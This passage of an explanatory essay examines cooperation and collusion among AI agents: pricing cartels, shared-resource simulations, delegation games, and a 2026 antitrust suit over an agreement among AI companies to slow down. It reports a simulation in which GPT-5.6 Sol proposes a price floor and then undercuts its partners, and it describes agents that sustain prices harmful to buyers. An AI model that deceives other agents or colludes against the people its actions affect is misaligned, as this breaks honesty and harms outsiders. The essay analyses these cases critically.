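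Differences between sellers can also undermine collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which high prices are harder to sustain when some sellers are less patient than others. In the cartel, for example, a firm does better by cutting its price if it values the next period less than a third as much as the present one, however patient its rival is.

Agents that can talk may make explicit deals. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Andon Labs, which tests AI safety, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email each other under pseudonyms. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), drinks cost them $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its price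 to $2.14.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a bad partner to the other sellers because it deceived them, but its customers gained only a cent a bottle from this. It also lost the contest to Claude Opus 5, which finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

### When restraint helps everyone

Pricing agents that keep prices high are showing restraint for each other's benefit. The same restraint can be good for everyone when agents share a resource they could use up. In GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues (2024) that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models fished in a shared lake, grazed animals on a common pasture or managed pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. Those models are old, so the figure doesn't show how current ones would do.

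Suppose five boats share a lake that holds 100 fish, and at the end of each month the remaining fish double in number, up to 100. If every boat catches 10 fish a month, 50 remain and the lake refills, so they can go on forever. If every boat catches 20, the lake is empty after a month. If only one boat catches 20, it gains 10 fish, but the lake refills only to 80, and all five boats share the loss of the other 20.

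The boats face the same temptation as the firms in the cartel, and similar strategies could keep them cooperating, but the effect on buyers is different. When the boats limit their catch, buyers get 50 fish in the first month instead of 100. After two months they have had 100 fish, as many as they would have got if the boats had emptied the lake, and from then on they have more. The cartel's customers pay more in every period and get no later benefit.

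An observer who watched the boats for only one month would see sellers restricting supply, as a cartel does. To judge their restraint, we have to know how the fish stock recovers, which we can't learn from how the boats interact.

### Agents and the people they act for

Even without outsiders, an agent that is loyal to its owner may not serve the owner well. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut et al., 2024) studies situations in which several people, called principals, each delegate their decisions to an AI agent. It separates control, which is how well each agent serves its own principal, from cooperation, which is how well the agents work together. Both depend on the agents' goals (alignment) and skill (capabilities).

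| | Alignment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Does my agent want what I want? | Is it good at getting it? |
| **Cooperation** | Do the agents want similar things? | Do they find outcomes that are good for all of them? |

Suppose two people want only money, and their agents play the giving game for them. If both agents are perfectly loyal and skilled, both withhold, and each person gets 0 when each could have had 2. This happens even though each person controls their agent well.

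One way to get there is to make the agents less loyal. If each agent cares half as much about the other person's money as about its own principal's, both give, and each person gets 2. But someone who sends such an agent to meet a perfectly loyal one gets −1. Choosing an agent is therefore like choosing a move in the giving game, and each person does better by choosing the loyal agent, whatever the other does.

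The other way is to make the agents better at cooperating without changing their goals. If they can sign an enforceable contract, two perfectly loyal agents will agree to give, because each principal gains 2 from the deal.

Sourbut and colleagues show that control and cooperation are together necessary and sufficient for good outcomes, but they consider only outcomes for the principals. If two firms have pricing agents that are loyal, skilled and good at making deals with each other, both control and cooperation are excellent, but the firms' customers pay the monopoly price. The customers' outcomes count in the analysis only if they are also principals with their own agents.

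The model also assumes that each principal has one agent and acts only through that agent. Sourbut and colleagues leave other arrangements to future work, but they already matter in practice. For example, if two rival shops hired the same agent to set their prices, there might be no separate agents to compete.

### An agreement to slow down

The outcome of a lawsuit from September 2026 depends on whether a group's restraint is more like the cartel's or the fishing boats'. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development.

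Much of the alleged coordination took place on September 12, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down and improving safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied the same day that they agreed. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a global effort.

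The plaintiffs see the agreement among the main rivals to go more slowly as a cartel. They argue that competition would have given subscribers better products sooner, and that the agreement takes some of that value away. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also deny that the agreement would make AI safer. Their lead lawyer argues that AI could escape human control if safety is left to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

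On the other reading, the companies are more like the fishing boats. If rapid development makes people more likely to lose control of AI, slowing down protects everyone, including subscribers. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals while getting only a small part of the benefit. Letting each company decide for itself, which the plaintiffs accept, is then like playing the giving game without a contract. The July statement suggests that people inside the companies see their position this way.

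Each company's incentives could be the same on both readings, since either way it would rather its rivals slow down than slow down itself. The readings differ in how the slowdown affects everyone else. To choose between them, we would need to know how much a slowdown hurts subscribers, how much it reduces the danger, and whether the companies used the extra time to make their systems safer or just spent less.

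A slowdown could be good for the public and still be illegal for companies to arrange among themselves. Whether the companies made an agreement at all is a separate question. Amodei had written that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the discussions, and that this would take a narrow waiver of antitrust law. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported.

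### Would more cooperative skill be better for everyone?

The skills that would protect a lake can also sustain a cartel, so it isn't obvious that developers should try to make AI agents better at cooperating. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Allan Dafoe and colleagues hypothesized that large improvements in cooperative skill will be good for people on balance, provided the improvements are widely shared.

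The condition about sharing matters because the people a cartel would harm could use the same skills to resist it. Suppose the cartel's high prices cost its customers 4 in total. They might offer one firm 3 to cut its price, as the added player could have done, leading the other firm to cut too. With 100 customers, each would pay 0.03 to avoid losing 0.04.

But each customer would do better still by letting the other 99 pay. The customers therefore face their own dilemma, and it involves 100 people rather than the cartel's two firms, so equal skill might not help both sides equally. AI agents could make it much easier for customers to organise, for example by signing contracts that take effect only if enough others sign, but nobody has shown that this would match what sellers' agents can do.

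The skill may not be widely shared. Sellers have a direct reason to pay for agents that raise their profits, while some of the people affected can't hire an agent, such as those born after a resource has run out.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with what people want. The pricing experiments partly support this warning. The Q-learning programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on high prices, while GPT-4 agents reached them within 300. But greater skill doesn't have to mean higher prices. In the market studied by Bichler and colleagues, language models left buyers with anything from 15 to 95 percent of the gains, depending on how the researchers deployed them.

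Testing the hypothesis as a whole would be hard, because someone would have to weigh saved lakes against successful cartels. Individual tests of cooperative skill can at least include someone outside the deal. If a test scores agents only on their combined payoff, the agents that form the best cartel will score highest.

### What a designer should state

A designer who calls a system of agents cooperative should say who is cooperating, what they could have done instead, what the result is compared with, and who else it affects. The market with two agents that change prices frequently is an example.

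| What to state | In this market |
|---|---|
| **The parties** | Two pricing agents and the sellers they act for |
| **The options** | Any price up to 0.36 in every period, with past prices visible and no messages |
| **The baseline** | The price that competition leads to, about 0.113 |
| **The outsiders** | The buyers |

Each unit costs 0.10 and sells for at most 0.36, so the buyer and the sellers divide a gain of 0.26 on each sale. The buyers' shares of 95 and 15 percent imply the following average prices and gains per unit.

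| | Price | Buyers' gain | Sellers' combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Periodic pricing (baseline)** | 0.113 | 0.247 | 0.013 |
| **Frequent pricing** | 0.321 | 0.039 | 0.221 |

The sellers gain 0.208 per unit over the baseline, and the buyers lose the same amount. The designer can accurately say that the frequent-pricing agents achieve more for the two sellers together, but should add that the whole gain comes from the buyers.

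The description depends on the baseline. A seller could compare the price of 0.321 with the monopoly price of 0.36 and claim to be giving buyers a discount of 0.039. But the monopoly price is what buyers would pay if the sellers didn't compete at all, so this comparison can't show whether the agents have weakened competition.

The outsiders' losses can also be larger than the sellers' gains. In this market, people buy the same amount at any price up to 0.36, so higher prices within that range only move money from buyers to sellers. But in the market similar to the one Fish and colleagues used, some customers stop buying when prices rise. Bichler and colleagues found that frequent-pricing agents there destroyed 12.9 percent of the total gains that competition would have produced.

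Buyers can lose even when the sellers aren't cooperating. When Bichler and colleagues matched a periodic-pricing language model against older learning programs such as PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, buyers kept only 72 to 84 percent of the gains. The older programs were still experimenting with high prices, and the language model took more than 70 percent of the profit by undercutting them. A designer who looked only at the buyers' losses might mistake this for collusion. The designer could check by making one seller cut its price and seeing whether the other punishes it and whether prices then climb back.
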